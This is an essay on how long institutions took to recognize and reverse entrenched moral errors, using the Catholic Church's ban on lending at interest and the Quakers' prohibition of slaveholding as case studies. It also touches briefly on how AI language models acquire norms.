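# How long institutions took to recognize and reverse entrenched moral errors, and what this implies for norms built into AI

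## What counts as an entrenched moral error, and how to date its end

Churches, courts, hospitals and governments run on norms, meaning standing rules about what people must, may and must not do. Some of these rules turn out to be morally mistaken, and institutions vary widely in how long they take to give them up. The United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its Constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, while the Catholic Church condemned lending at interest for many centuries. Such reversals now have practical relevance because companies build norms into AI models that very large numbers of people consult.

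An entrenched moral error is a norm that an institution taught, enforced or built into its procedures, and that people now widely judge wrong. Procedures count because staff can apply a norm by filling in a form or running a formula, even if none of them would state it aloud.

A purely factual mistake is not a moral error. A harbour authority that prints the wrong depth on a chart may cause deaths, but its mistake involves no view about whose lives matter, and a new sounding settles the question. In practice the two kinds of error are hard to separate, because people defend norms with factual claims. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, imagines two advocates of genocide against Jews. One thinks it a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, which is a moral mistake, and the other believes in a Jewish plot against civilization, which is a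 factual one. Williams considers them about equally guilty. Smyth, in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, doubts that many historical errors were factual at root. Someone who wants cockroaches exterminated "because they spread disease" would probably still want it after learning that they do not, since the disgust came first. This suggests a rough test for institutions. If a norm persists after people correct the factual claim that supposedly justified it, the error was at least partly moral.

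An entrenched error also differs from an individual's wrongdoing because it belongs to the institution, whose rules allow or require it. A bank clerk who steals from customers, by contrast, breaks the bank's own rules.

### Permitting what is wrong, forbidding what is harmless

Institutions can err by permitting what is wrong or by forbidding what is harmless. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell list practices that people once thought permissible and now rightly condemn, including footbinding, duelling, torture and sex with a spouse who does not consent. They also list things that people once condemned and now rightly accept, such as interracial marriage, same-sex relations and lending money at interest. They call rules that forbid harmless things "invalid moral norms" or "surplus moral constraints".

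Buchanan and Powell argue that surplus constraints do have victims, though these are easy to overlook, which makes such constraints seem like the lesser evil. A gay man who has absorbed the belief that his desires are sinful may go without love and partnership for life, even after the state has repealed every law against him. A society that treats lending for profit as immoral may stay poor.

How an error ends probably also depends on whether the rule forbids something harmless or permits a wrong. People have a motive to break a rule that forbids something harmless, so practice may change well before the rule does. Those who benefit from a permitted wrong have no similar motive to give it up, and the practice may continue after the rule is repealed.

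Dropping a prohibition is not always progress. Buchanan and Powell point out that many Germans under Nazi rule came to accept treatment of Jews that they would earlier have thought immoral, and that eugenic propaganda persuaded some Americans that compulsory sterilization was a duty. Each reversal therefore has to be judged on its merits.

### Five dates

An entrenched moral error has no single duration, because it has several beginnings and several ends. Five dates cover most of what matters. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

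| Date | What it marks | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The institution demonstrably applies the norm | 1800: a ministry orders teachers to make left-handed pupils write with the right hand |
| First recorded objection | The earliest surviving statement, made to or within the institution, that the norm is wrong | 1830: a teacher writes to the ministry that the order is cruel |
| Formal reversal | A ruling, law, guideline or code change withdraws the norm | 1905: the ministry deletes the order |
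| Change in practice | Most people acting for the institution have stopped following the norm | 1940: most teachers let pupils choose |
| Recognition | The institution itself says that the norm was mistaken | 1985: a minister says so in parliament |

The error lasted 105 years if counted from the policy's adoption to its formal reversal. For the pupils it lasted 140, because teachers went on forcing hands for 35 years after the order was withdrawn. The ministry took 185 years to admit the mistake. Measuring how fast it responded to criticism means counting from 1830, which gives 75 years to the formal reversal. All four figures are correct, so a comparison between two institutions means little unless it uses the same starting and ending events for both.

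Some of the dates are also less certain than others. A formal reversal usually leaves a dated document. The first objection may be much older than the first surviving record of one, because the people whom a norm harmed were often the least able to leave records. Change in practice can usually be dated only to a range, since few institutions count how many of their staff still follow an abandoned rule. Recognition may never come. Redress, which means compensation, an apology or restored entitlements for those harmed, may come at a different time from the other changes, or never.

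### Who is entitled to call it an error

Calling a past norm an error assumes a standard by which it fails. Moral realists hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. On their view, slavery was wrong in Rome even though the Romans approved of it, and a later observer who says so is stating a truth.

Realists have to explain how the later observer knows that the earlier view was wrong. Smyth imagines a woman, Suzy, who looks at a stick in an aquarium and trusts her eyes. She need not worry if one normally sighted person disagrees, but if ten thousand do, she has to explain why eyesight like hers misled them and not her. Past generations that accepted slavery and the rule of men over women are like the ten thousand. Smyth finds that each of the usual explanations for their error either covers too little of the history or applies just as well to people today. Organized religion,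 for example, supported some bad norms, but modern belief in equality also descends from the idea that all souls are equal before God. Most people who reject realism need an explanation too, if they still want to say that slaveholders were mistaken.

Constructivists think that people make moral standards rather than discover them, and that the valid norms are those an idealized process of reasoning would produce. No church council or legislature has ever reasoned under ideal conditions, so constructivists can still say that such an institution got its norms wrong. Buchanan and Powell also conclude that present-day judgements are provisional under both realism and constructivism, since realists may not have found all the moral facts and constructivists may not have reasoned well enough.

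Only a blunter relativism, in which a period's dominant standards settle what is true in that period, rules out past error. People often appeal to something like it in public arguments about statues. In *It was a Different Time* (2024), Archer and Matheson examine the claim that nobody should judge Winston Churchill by today's standards, and they find that relativism supports it poorly. A relativist cannot praise people who resisted the standards of their own day. It is also unclear whose standards count, since the Bengalis who starved in the 1943 famine did not share those of the English ruling class. And the complaint that it is unfair to judge people by later standards is itself a moral claim, so a consistent relativist would have to let today's majority decide whether it is true.

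A more modest position survives these objections. An eighteenth-century schoolmaster who beat his pupils did wrong, but he may not deserve blame if he had no reasonable way of knowing better. Archer and Matheson find this more plausible, though they doubt that it excuses a national leader who helped to shape the opinions of his time. To call a norm an error, we need only judge that it was wrong. But the date of the first recorded objection matters for blame, because if a clear objection reached the people in charge early on, it is harder to say that they could not have known.

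Conservatives also worry that a norm which has lasted for centuries probably serves some purpose its critics have missed. Buchanan and Powell reply that bad norms can last for many reasons. Some suit a powerful class, for instance, and others are "culturally entrenched", meaning so tied to the rest of a culture that changing them would force disruptive changes elsewhere. They grant that abolishing a rule can do unforeseen damage, which is one reason they think people may judge such changes better in hindsight. Opponents of interracial marriage predicted that legalizing it would bring social chaos, and people today can check that it did not.

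Buchanan and Powell also begin to answer Smyth. They retell a story from Tocqueville about a French aristocrat before the Revolution who, in an affectionate letter to her daughter, remarks in passing, with approval, that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. On this account, extreme inequality had left her unable to see her neighbours as people who suffer. Moral judgement should be more reliable where those affected by a norm can answer back as equals, and that is a real difference between some past societies and some present ones. This seems to us the most promising kind of explanation, but it covers only errors about people who were once silenced and now have a voice, not errors about animals or future generations, who still cannot answer back.

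### Williams's argument that the present is no exception

If earlier societies missed serious wrongs, ours may too. Williams gives two arguments that liberal Western societies are probably committing at least one moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many people share responsibility. His examples of possible catastrophes involve roughly a million victims a year, or something morally comparable.

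The inductive argument starts from Williams's claim that almost every other society has oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, waged needless wars or tortured as a matter of course, and that many of those responsible sincerely thought themselves good. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would therefore be surprising if the present generation were the first without such a blind spot.

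Williams says that he is no historian and that this is largely his own impression. John Danaher, in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe* (2019), calls the assumption that the present resembles the past the weakest premise, but sees no good reason to think that moral knowledge is now complete. That seems right, but history also includes the corrections of past errors, and a society that has already dropped slavery and judicial torture may have fewer catastrophes left to find. The induction from past errors makes it very likely that some error remains, but it is weaker evidence that the error is on the scale Williams has in mind.

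The argument does not require certainty that slavery was wrong. A contributor to The Philosopher asks how anyone can be sure of that if moral opinion keeps changing, and this doubt might seem to undermine the argument. But societies have contradicted one another on slavery, and Williams assumes his readers are realists, who hold that contradictory moral views cannot both be right. Some society has therefore been badly wrong, whichever it was.

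The disjunctive argument relies on probability rather than history. Williams lists areas in which a society might be catastrophically mistaken, including abortion, imprisonment, world poverty, the treatment of animals and duties to future people. Suppose someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that current practice is not a catastrophe. The chance that all 15 judgements are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, which leaves about a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. In general, with *n* independent questions and a probability *p* of error on each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

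The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. With a 1% chance of error on each question instead of 5%, the result falls from 54% to 14%, and it takes 69 questions to pass one half. The result also depends on whether the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error would be only 5% if all 15 always occurred together, because a single deep mistake lay behind them, and 75% if no two could occur together. Williams expects the true figure to be towards the high end because many possible errors exclude each other. A state, for example, cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks that a full list would be far longer than 15. Both points are fair, but nobody has measured the 5%, so the 54% is best read as an illustration of how small doubts add up.

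Williams argues that guarding against each possible catastrophe separately will not work, because precautions use up resources and often conflict, and people cannot guard against an error nobody has thought of. He recommends getting better at recognizing wrongs and keeping society flexible enough to stop them. These correspond to the two parts of correctability, which is how readily people can recognize that a norm is wrong and change it. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. The amendment was an attempt at value lock-in, a state in which a set of values is so well protected that later reflection can no longer change it.

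Danaher objects that if moral uncertainty runs as deep as Williams says, flexibility is itself a risk, because rigid constitutions also hold back revolutionaries with terrible ideas. This is a strong objection to making every rule easy to change, but a weaker one to changes that a society can try on a small scale and reverse. Buchanan and Powell recommend one such approach, trying a reform in a single jurisdiction first, for much the same reason.

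### How a language model acquires norms

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, acquires norms in three ways. First, developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up the writers' patterns of approval and condemnation, including attitudes that no developer chose. Second, people or other AI models rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Whatever the raters reward becomes the working norm, even if the developer intended something else. Third, developers write documents that describe the behaviour they want, from short lists of rules to long statements of values, and use them to instruct raters, grade answers or train the model. If the developer publishes such a document, outsiders can read it as they would a statute and date each change. Norms that come from the training text or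 the ratings are stored in the model's numerical parameters, where no one can simply read them. To establish that a model has adopted such a norm, and when, someone usually has to test how successive versions behave.

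## The Catholic Church's ban on lending at interest

In about 1450 the Catholic Church taught that a lender who took back more than the sum lent had committed a mortal sin, the gravest kind. Medieval theologians called any profit on a loan, however small, "usury", a word now used for extortionate interest. The American legal scholar John T. Noonan (1966), in *Authority, Usury and Contraception*, describes how far the rule reached. It covered loans to the rich as well as the poor, and loans for trade as well as for food. Lenders could not charge for the risk that a borrower might never repay. Even a lender who asked for nothing extra but hoped to get it was guilty of "mental usury". Usurers and their heirs had to give back the profit.

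The Church accepted investment in principle. A merchant could invest in a partnership and share the profit if he also risked losing his capital. He could buy an annuity, and a lender who suffered an actual loss through lending could ask for compensation. These permissions later became the main means of undoing the ban.

### Scripture, councils and the argument from barren money

Theologians in 1450 found the ban in both Testaments. Deuteronomy forbade Israelites to lend at usury to one another but allowed it with foreigners. Ezekiel and the Psalms made no such exception, and Ezekiel listed the usurer alongside the robber and the idolater. In the Latin Bible's Gospel of Luke, Jesus commands his followers to lend "hoping nothing thereby". Some modern translators prefer "never despairing", a reading that Noonan says medieval scholars did not know.

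The Council of Nicaea forbade clergy to take usury in 325. Pope Leo the Great condemned it for laypeople too in a letter of 443, which is a reasonable date for the norm's adoption. The heaviest penalties came much later. The Second Lateran Council cut usurers off from the consolations of the Church in 1139, and the Third denied known usurers a Christian burial in 1179. Pope Clement V's decree from the Council of Vienne, which Noonan dates to 1314, ordered that anyone who stubbornly maintained that usury was no sin be punished as a heretic. Popes also refused to make exceptions. Alexander III told an archbishop of Palermo that no dispensation was possible, even to raise ransoms for captives.

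The best-known argument for the ban was that money is barren. Aristotle held that people invented money for exchange, so making it breed more money was the most unnatural way to get rich. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, added that God had given fertility only to creatures with two sexes.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas relied on a better argument, which *Is Usury Still a Sin?* (Storck, 2009) sets out and defends. The owner of a house can let a tenant use it and then get the same house back, so the house and its use can be priced separately. But using wine means drinking it, so someone who charged for a bottle and then again for its use would be selling one thing twice. Aquinas thought that money resembled wine, since people use it by spending it. He concluded that a borrower who returns the same amount has paid in full, and that any further charge is for something that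 does not exist.

This argument does not depend on whether money is fertile, but it leaves out time. A lender who hands over 100 today and gets 100 back in a year has gone a year without it, and may have missed a chance to use it. Aquinas accepted compensation for a loss the lender suffered, but not for a profit the lender might have made, because he held that future gains are never certain. Later theologians dropped that objection, and the rest of the ban's history depends largely on this change.

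### What bankers were already doing

As far as any written record shows, the bishops and theologians of 1450 unanimously supported the ban, but some of the laity in the banking cities did not. Noonan infers from the decree of Vienne that some bankers were already claiming a moral right to interest where the prince's law allowed it. By the middle of the fifteenth century, citizens in Siena were objecting explicitly, telling the preacher Bernardine that the state could not exist without usury. He replied that this was blasphemy, because God would not have commanded the impossible.

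In Florence, wealthy Catholics deposited money with the Medici bank and expected a return. Theologians classed deposits as loans, so the return was usury. The bank and its customers complied partly with the rule by making interest payable "at the discretion" of the bank, so that nobody was assured a profit. Theologians still objected, because they considered even the hope of profit sinful. The Medici avoided open pawnbroking and the direct discounting of bills, so they seem to have taken part of the rule seriously, but their enormous credit business broke the rest of it.

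Local clergy found the ban hard to apply. Florence forced its citizens to lend to the city and paid them interest, and a market developed in these claims. Archbishop Antoninus thought buying the claims at a discount was wrong, but he would not impose his opinion and advised preachers to avoid the topic.

The bankers' behaviour shows that the people who understood credit best could see a difference between exploiting a poor borrower and financing a merchant, which the official definition ignored. It does not by itself show that the ban was mistaken, because bankers had an interest in the outcome. They also had little chance to argue for this distinction openly, since there was a penalty for denying that usury was a sin. Storck observes that hardly any Catholic of the period defended usury itself, and that the controversy was over which contracts counted as usury.

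### Three ways round the rule

According to Noonan, theologians did most of the rewriting of the ban between 1450 and 1600. They kept the rule that nobody may profit from a loan but changed what it covered.

The first method was to widen the grounds for compensation. Aquinas had allowed a lender to recover a loss caused by the loan, such as having to sell a field cheaply to raise the money. Later theologians also accepted gain forgone. Suppose a merchant could have bought wool with his 100 and resold it for 108. If he lends the money instead, he may ask for 8 as compensation, not as profit. Few lenders could make this claim in a village with few openings for investment, but nearly anyone with spare money could in a commercial city. An essay in the Church Life Journal that argues for a revised form of the ban calls this justification circular, because a lender may demand a return on the ground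 that he could get one elsewhere. Markets do set a price for money this way, but that is an objection only if the price is unjust to begin with.

Annuities offered another way around the ban. An investor paid a farmer 100, say, for the right to 5 a year from the farm's produce. Legally, this was a sale of future income, not a loan. Pope Martin V approved the more conservative versions in 1425. Lawyers then extended the form to income from a city's taxes or a person's future work, and some contracts let either side end the arrangement. An investor who could demand his 100 back, and collected 5 a year until then, was in effect lending at 5 per cent.

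The triple contract went furthest in getting around the ban. Two people signed a partnership agreement, then two more agreements with each other. Suppose one of them puts 100 into a trading venture and can expect a profit of 10.

| Contract | What the investor gives up | What the investor then has |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 100 in capital | An expected profit of 10, with the capital at risk |
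| Insurance of the capital | 3 of the expected profit | An expected profit of 7, with the capital safe |
| Sale of the uncertain profit | The uncertain 7 | A certain 5, with the capital safe |

The trading partner owes the investor 105 whether the venture earns 20 or the ship sinks. This amounts to a loan of 100 at 5 per cent, although neither of them has signed a loan. Partnership, insurance and the sale of an uncertain claim were each lawful, which made it hard to explain why combining them should be a sin. The obvious answer is that someone who bears no risk of loss is not a partner, and Sixtus V seemed to condemn the arrangement in a bull of 1586. Theologians replied that his wording was ambiguous and that he had only made a rule of Church law, not declared what natural law requires, and the contract stayed in wide use.

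Thirteenth-century traders used a "sea loan" in which the lender bore the risk of losing his capital, but Gregory IX still condemned it as usury. By the end of the sixteenth century, respectable theologians were defending a contract in which the investor bore no such risk. This is some of the best evidence that the substance of the rule had changed, whether or not its wording had.

Opinion changed gradually. The American historian Andrew Dickson White, in *From Leviticus to Political Economy*, describes how a Benedictine canon lawyer named Vilagut still defended the old doctrine in full in 1589. He wanted to bar usurers from confession, the sacraments and the universities. But Noonan judges that by the seventeenth century the revised rules could accommodate almost every modern credit transaction.

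### From restatement to toleration

The Church still reaffirmed the ban in 1745, when a dispute over a contract reached Rome. In *Vix pervenit*, a letter to the bishops of Italy, Benedict XIV repeated that any gain above the sum lent is "illicit and usurious". He rejected the usual excuses that the charge was moderate, that the borrower was rich, or that the borrower would use the money profitably. He allowed that other grounds for payment may exist alongside a loan and that people may invest through other contracts, warning only against assuming that such grounds are always present.

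Benedict made no decision on the contract that had caused the dispute. He also told those who saw usury in every profit and those who saw it in none to avoid extremes and stop insulting each other. So the letter restated the principle in full but left the existing ways around it in place. Benedict's friend Scipione Maffei wrote a treatise defending interest in terms close to those of the Protestant reformer John Calvin.

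Civil law was also coming to permit interest. The Catholic Encyclopedia's article on usury, written by the Jesuit Arthur Vermeersch and reproduced by New Advent, records that Germany allowed interest at 5 per cent as early as the sixteenth century and that France forbade it until October 1789. Priests then had to hear the confessions of people who lent legally at interest, and they asked Rome what to do. *Sanctae Apostolicae Sedis responsa circa lucrum ex mutuo*, printed in 1834, collects Rome's answers from 1822 to February 1833, and more followed up to 1836. Roman officials told confessors, in effect, not to disturb such lenders. According to the encyclopedia's article on interest, republished as Catholic Answers' *Interest (Monetary)*, a lender could now charge a moderate rate without anyone asking whether lending had cost him anything. In *La question économique*, the French priest Morel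 remarked that Catholics' conduct on loans had become very different from that of their ancestors.

In 1836 the Holy Office, the Roman department responsible for doctrine, also extended Benedict's letter from Italy to the whole Church. Within a few years, Rome had formally widened the ban and told priests not to enforce it against ordinary lenders. Local clergy took time to adjust. Hudon's *Prêtres et prêteurs au XIXe siècle* describes how priests in Quebec debated the matter on and off from the late eighteenth century until about 1868.

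The 1917 Code of Canon Law came closest to a formal reversal. Canon 1543 kept the old principle that a lender may take no profit by reason of the loan itself, but it permitted lenders to agree on the legal rate of interest unless that rate was clearly excessive. The essay *Cue for Portia* stresses that this did not recognize an inherent right of money to a return. Vermeersch had noted a few years before the code that the Holy See accepted interest in practice, even on Church property, but had issued no doctrinal decree on the subject.

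The code came 1,474 years after Leo's letter. Counting from the protests in Siena, the Church took roughly 380 years to stop troubling lenders in confession and about 470 to change its law. Bankers had changed their practice earlier, but they were subject to the rule and did not apply it on the Church's behalf. Confessors did apply it, and their practice changed with the replies of the 1820s and 1830s. The Church has never said that the ban was a mistake, so there is no date at which it recognized the error.

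### Reversal, development or loss

Catholics still disagree about what happened to the usury ban, and the dispute bears on whether other Church teachings can change. Noonan published his 1966 article while a papal commission was considering whether to relax the ban on contraception. He argued that the usury rule had changed even though the authority behind it in 1450 was at least as strong as the authority behind the rule on contraception.

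At that time he did not describe the change as correcting an error. He thought that the ban had protected the poor in a village economy, and that theologians had rewritten it to serve the same purpose in a commercial one. As Swaner reads him in a review of the same title, he was blunter in his later book *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005), where he held that the teaching on usury had changed definitively and that people now see the old teaching as erroneous.

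The American cardinal Avery Dulles rejected this in *Development or Reversal?*, for First Things. He argued that the biblical authors meant to stop the rich from exploiting the destitute, and that once lenders began to finance industry, moralists learned to allow fair compensation for time, expense and risk. In his view the Church had "clarified rather than overturned" its teaching, and it still condemns exorbitant interest. Others make a similar case by pointing to the later followers of Aquinas. According to *Usury and Interest*, these followers never forgot his doctrine and argued carefully about how to apply it.

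Cathleen Kaveny, a former law clerk of Noonan's, suggests in *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* (1999) that the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Nobody disputes that the Church came to permit an act it had prohibited. The reasoning changed from "lending at interest is always wrong" to something like "it is always wrong in precapitalist societies", which one can describe as a refinement. The difficulty lies in the official pronouncements, where she finds the change on usury the most radical of the five she considers, which include slavery and religious toleration.

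Dulles's account does not fit those pronouncements well. If the Church had always meant to condemn only exorbitant or exploitative interest, Benedict had no reason to condemn a moderate charge to a rich borrower who would profit from the loan. Benedict's concession that lenders could be paid on other grounds supports a better defence of continuity. In a modern economy almost everyone with savings could invest them elsewhere, so almost every lender forgoes a gain, and the old principle permits nearly all interest without any change in its wording. This defence is coherent, but many Florentine lenders of 1450 could have invested elsewhere too, and the theologians of the day still taught that they sinned by charging interest. Even if Dulles is right that the principle was sound, the Church applied it for centuries in places where the reason for it no longer held. In that case, the Church adapted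 slowly to new facts and harmed the people it condemned in the meantime.

If the later Noonan is right, the error was deeper, because councils, popes and a unanimous body of theologians had forbidden something harmless. Their successors corrected the error by reinterpreting the ban, without retracting it. Reinterpretation lets an institution that claims it cannot err on such matters change course without giving up the claim, but it also makes the lesson easy to forget. Vermeersch argued that Benedict's letter was not infallible because he had addressed it only to the Italian bishops, and Kaveny points out that reformers make the same kind of argument about contraception, where conservatives resist it. Because the Church put no admission of error on record, each side can read the precedent in its own favour. Kaveny also suggests that people trust an authority more when it can deal openly with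 its past mistakes.

A smaller group holds that the ban was right. Storck maintains that the Church never withdrew it and that charging for a loan as such remains unjust. Practical Distributism's *Our Usurious Economy* (2022) says nineteenth-century confessors were lenient because it was difficult to tell just interest from unjust in a complicated economy. The essay in the Church Life Journal concedes that nobody has a theory of usury that is both coherent and practical, and proposes a narrower rule based on the ideas of the writer Hilaire Belloc. Lenders could earn a return only on loans that turn out to be productive. If a loan of 100 produced nothing, the borrower would owe only the 100, and every payment would count towards it.

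This proposal keeps the concern for trapped borrowers and drops the condemnation of ordinary commercial credit, which seems the right part to drop. Storck's stricter position depends on Aquinas's comparison of money with wine, so it too neglects time. But if Storck is right, the Church lost a true norm through the same steps that Noonan describes as progress: profitable evasion, clever contracts and confessors who stopped asking. Those steps would weaken a sound rule as easily as a bad one. Noonan himself saw the danger of treating widespread disobedience as proof that a doctrine is wrong, since many Catholic generals appear never to have followed the Church's doctrine of just war.

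## How the Quakers came to forbid slaveholding

The Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey declared in 1754 that it was unjust to live off the labour of slaves, but they did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. Critics had been making the case to them since 1688. The ban still came long before the Catholic Church condemned slavery outright. The Quakers also acknowledged the wrong before changing their rule, whereas the Church changed its rule on interest without ever saying that the old one was mistaken.

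The Quakers, formally the Religious Society of Friends, are a Protestant movement that began in England in the mid-seventeenth century. Many early members in the colonies bought slaves. In 1671 the movement's founder, George Fox, advised owners in Barbados to treat slaves gently and free them after a term of years, perhaps thirty.

Quakers along the Delaware River answered to Philadelphia Yearly Meeting. Its official history, *A Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* (1843), describes how it worked. Preparative meetings got business ready for monthly meetings, which carried most of it out. Quarterly meetings supervised both, and the yearly meeting made the rules for everyone. Jean Soderlund's *Quakers and Slavery* (1985) explains that a decision required the "sense of the meeting", a general agreement that members took to reflect God's will. Members did not vote, so the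 existing rule stood if respected members kept objecting to a change.

### The Germantown petition

In April 1688 four Quakers from Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote to their monthly meeting protesting against what they called the traffic in "men-body". The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* reproduces their text. They pointed out that many people at sea were terrified of being captured and sold into slavery in Turkey, and asked how Christians who bought Africans were any better than the Turks. They said the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated applied regardless of descent or colour. Many of the Africans had been stolen, and they thought that anyone who buys stolen goods is as guilty as the thief. They also said that owners who sold husbands and wives apart were driving them into adultery.

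They also asked whether Quaker masters, as members of a pacifist church, would take up the sword against their slaves if the slaves rose up. They suggested that the slaves had as much right to fight for their freedom as the owners had to keep them enslaved. They ended by asking anyone who disagreed to explain where Christians got the liberty to treat people this way.

The records contain no answer to the petition. The monthly meeting found the matter "so weighty" that it preferred not to "meddle with it" and passed it to the quarterly meeting. On 4 June the quarterly meeting also found it too weighty to decide and sent it to the yearly meeting at Burlington, New Jersey. The yearly meeting declined to give "a positive judgment" because Quakers in so many other places were involved. Its own historians looked for the petition in the 1840s but could not find it and feared it was lost.

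Each meeting had a respectable reason to leave the question to a larger one, and the largest pointed to Quakers outside its authority. It did so again in 1712, asking the yearly meeting in London to consult the other American meetings and advise on slavery. According to Soderlund, the London meeting admitted the next year that the slave trade broke the Golden Rule but would not forbid members to take part in it.

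### Sixty years of caution

The next attack came in 1693, when followers of George Keith published *An Exhortation and Caution to Friends*, the first printed Quaker tract in the colonies against buying slaves. Keith was leading a breakaway over theology, which gave the yearly meeting an easy reason to ignore his followers on other subjects.

Loyal members had somewhat more success. Two of them, William Southeby and Cadwalader Morgan, persuaded the yearly meeting in 1696 to advise against importing slaves, but the meeting tightened its rules very slowly. From 1711 the monthly meeting at Chester, south-west of Philadelphia, repeatedly asked for something stronger. The yearly meeting responded in 1715 by telling members to "forbear judging or reflecting on one another" over slaveholding.

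| Year | What the yearly meeting decided | What happened to members who ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 | Members should not encourage the import of slaves | Nothing |
| 1716 | Members should avoid buying newly imported slaves | Nothing: this was "only caution and not censure" |
| 1730 | Members should be very cautious about buying them | Monthly meetings were to admonish them |
| 1758 | Members must not import, buy or sell slaves, and should free those they have | Exclusion from business meetings, and refusal of their donations |
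| 1774 | Members must not give slaves away either, and must release those fit for freedom | Expulsion for any transfer; loss of church duties for refusing to release |
| 1776 | Members must not own slaves | Expulsion |

Critics of slavery could not easily appeal to the wider membership. A committee called the overseers of the press checked members' writings, and publishing without its consent was grounds for "disownment", the Quaker term for expulsion. When Southeby published without permission in 1716, his monthly meeting threatened to disown him. Soderlund finds that the overseers blocked every paper against slavery before 1753. *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026), a conference paper, reports that by the 1740s at least five of the committee's seven members owned slaves. It attributes the delay in forbidding slaveholding more to the committee's control over publishing than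 to any weakness in the critics' arguments. Critics kept writing nonetheless, and Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* counts at least fifteen antislavery statements in the English-speaking Atlantic world by 1750, nearly all by Quakers.

Benjamin Lay was the least patient of the critics. He had seen slavery while living in Barbados. In 1737 he published *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, which accused leading Quakers by implication and sometimes directly. At the yearly meeting of 1738 he threw off his plain coat to reveal a military uniform, ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, and splashed the people sitting nearby. The meeting repudiated his book and told John Kinsey, who presided as clerk, to announce publicly that Quakers took no responsibility for him. Lay still called himself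 a Quaker, but according to Soderlund, his monthly meeting in England had expelled him years before. Abolition Seminar, a teaching site, less exactly describes the 1738 meeting's action as a formal disownment.

### From the 1754 epistle to the ban

John Woolman worked against slavery from inside the Quaker community. In 1742 his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for a Black woman. He wrote it, but told both the employer and the buyer that he thought slaveholding inconsistent with Christianity. Kaharas writes in *Some Considerations* that Woolman drafted an essay against slavery in 1746, when he was 26, and held it back for eight years. His dying father urged him to show it to the overseers, and he published it with their approval in 1754. The committee's membership had changed by then, and a history by Annapolis Friends (2023) lists Anthony Benezet, another determined opponent of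 slavery, among the overseers who approved the essay.

In the same year the yearly meeting sent its members an epistle, or official letter, against slavery. The 1843 history attributes it to Benezet, while an editor of Woolman's journal credits Woolman. Kaharas notes that Woolman neither signed it nor sat on the committee that drafted it. In the epistle, the meeting told members that "to live in ease and plenty" by the toil of people held by force was neither Christian nor just. It presented this as a restatement of an old concern, which made its record look better than it was. Still, 1754 is the best date for recognition, because the meeting was now condemning a practice that its rules continued to allow.

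The 1758 meeting went further, urging owners to free their slaves and approving four volunteers, including Woolman, to visit them at home. It also barred anyone who went on buying or selling slaves from taking part in church business. Woolman made his visits uncomfortable by insisting on paying for any work slaves did for him. By 1774, according to Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's history, members had stopped dealing in slaves, though the meetings had expelled few people for it. A committee of thirty-four then drafted tighter rules, and in 1776 the yearly meeting told monthly meetings to disown any member who still refused to free a slave after further visits.

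Most owners complied. Philadelphia's monthly meeting disowned seven members for slaveholding in 1778 and one in 1779, and reported in 1783 that its members owned no slaves. The last mention of members owning slaves in the yearly meeting's minutes is from 1781. The Quakers recognized the error 66 years after the Germantown petition, formally reversed it after 88, and changed their practice after about 94.

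A few former slaves also received redress. In 1778 a member at New Garden, Pennsylvania, told his monthly meeting that he was uneasy about Caesar, whom his father had kept as a slave for ten years past the age of 21 and then freed. Five members investigated and awarded Caesar £45, or £5 for each of the ten years except one, which they deducted for the cost of nursing him through smallpox. The heirs present agreed, and also released £42 that Caesar had been required to set aside as a condition of his freedom.

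The meetings' reports make the change look cleaner than it was for the people enslaved. As opinion turned against slavery, many Quakers sold their slaves instead of freeing them, according to Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project*. Others promised freedom only after more years of service or at the owner's death. The 1774 rule was partly meant to stop this. It required anyone who sold a slave to do whatever the monthly meeting thought necessary to restore that person's liberty, but this did not always work. At Salem in 1777, a member had sold two girls for long terms of service and came to regret it. One was soon free, but the meeting apparently never got the other girl's buyer to release her.

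### Why the rule changed when it did

By 1754 the audience for arguments against slavery had changed, but the arguments hardly had, so better arguments cannot explain the timing. That year's epistle appealed to the Golden Rule and condemned the theft of human beings and the separation of married couples. The Germantown petitioners had raised all three points 66 years earlier.

Soderlund describes the leaders of the 1730s as mostly wealthy and conservative, with many slave owners among them, and says that opponents of slavery took control of the yearly meeting early in the 1750s. The essay *Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)* (2024) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate that 70% of the yearly meeting's leaders owned slaves in 1681–1705, and only 10% did in 1754–1780. The two periods are half a century apart, so nearly all the early leaders must have died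 or retired by the second.

These figures fit the view that the institution changed because its leaders were replaced, but they do not prove it. The later period includes years when the new rules were already in force. After 1758, members who bought or sold slaves were disqualified from church business, and after 1774 so were members who refused to free them. Some of the fall in ownership therefore resulted from the rules rather than helping to bring them about. The figures also do not show why the newcomers owned fewer slaves. Some had probably grown up hearing the critics, which would mean that the critics persuaded the next generation more than the one they were addressing. The press committee offers more direct evidence for replacement. It blocked antislavery writing while most of its members owned slaves, and Woolman could publish once Benezet was on it.

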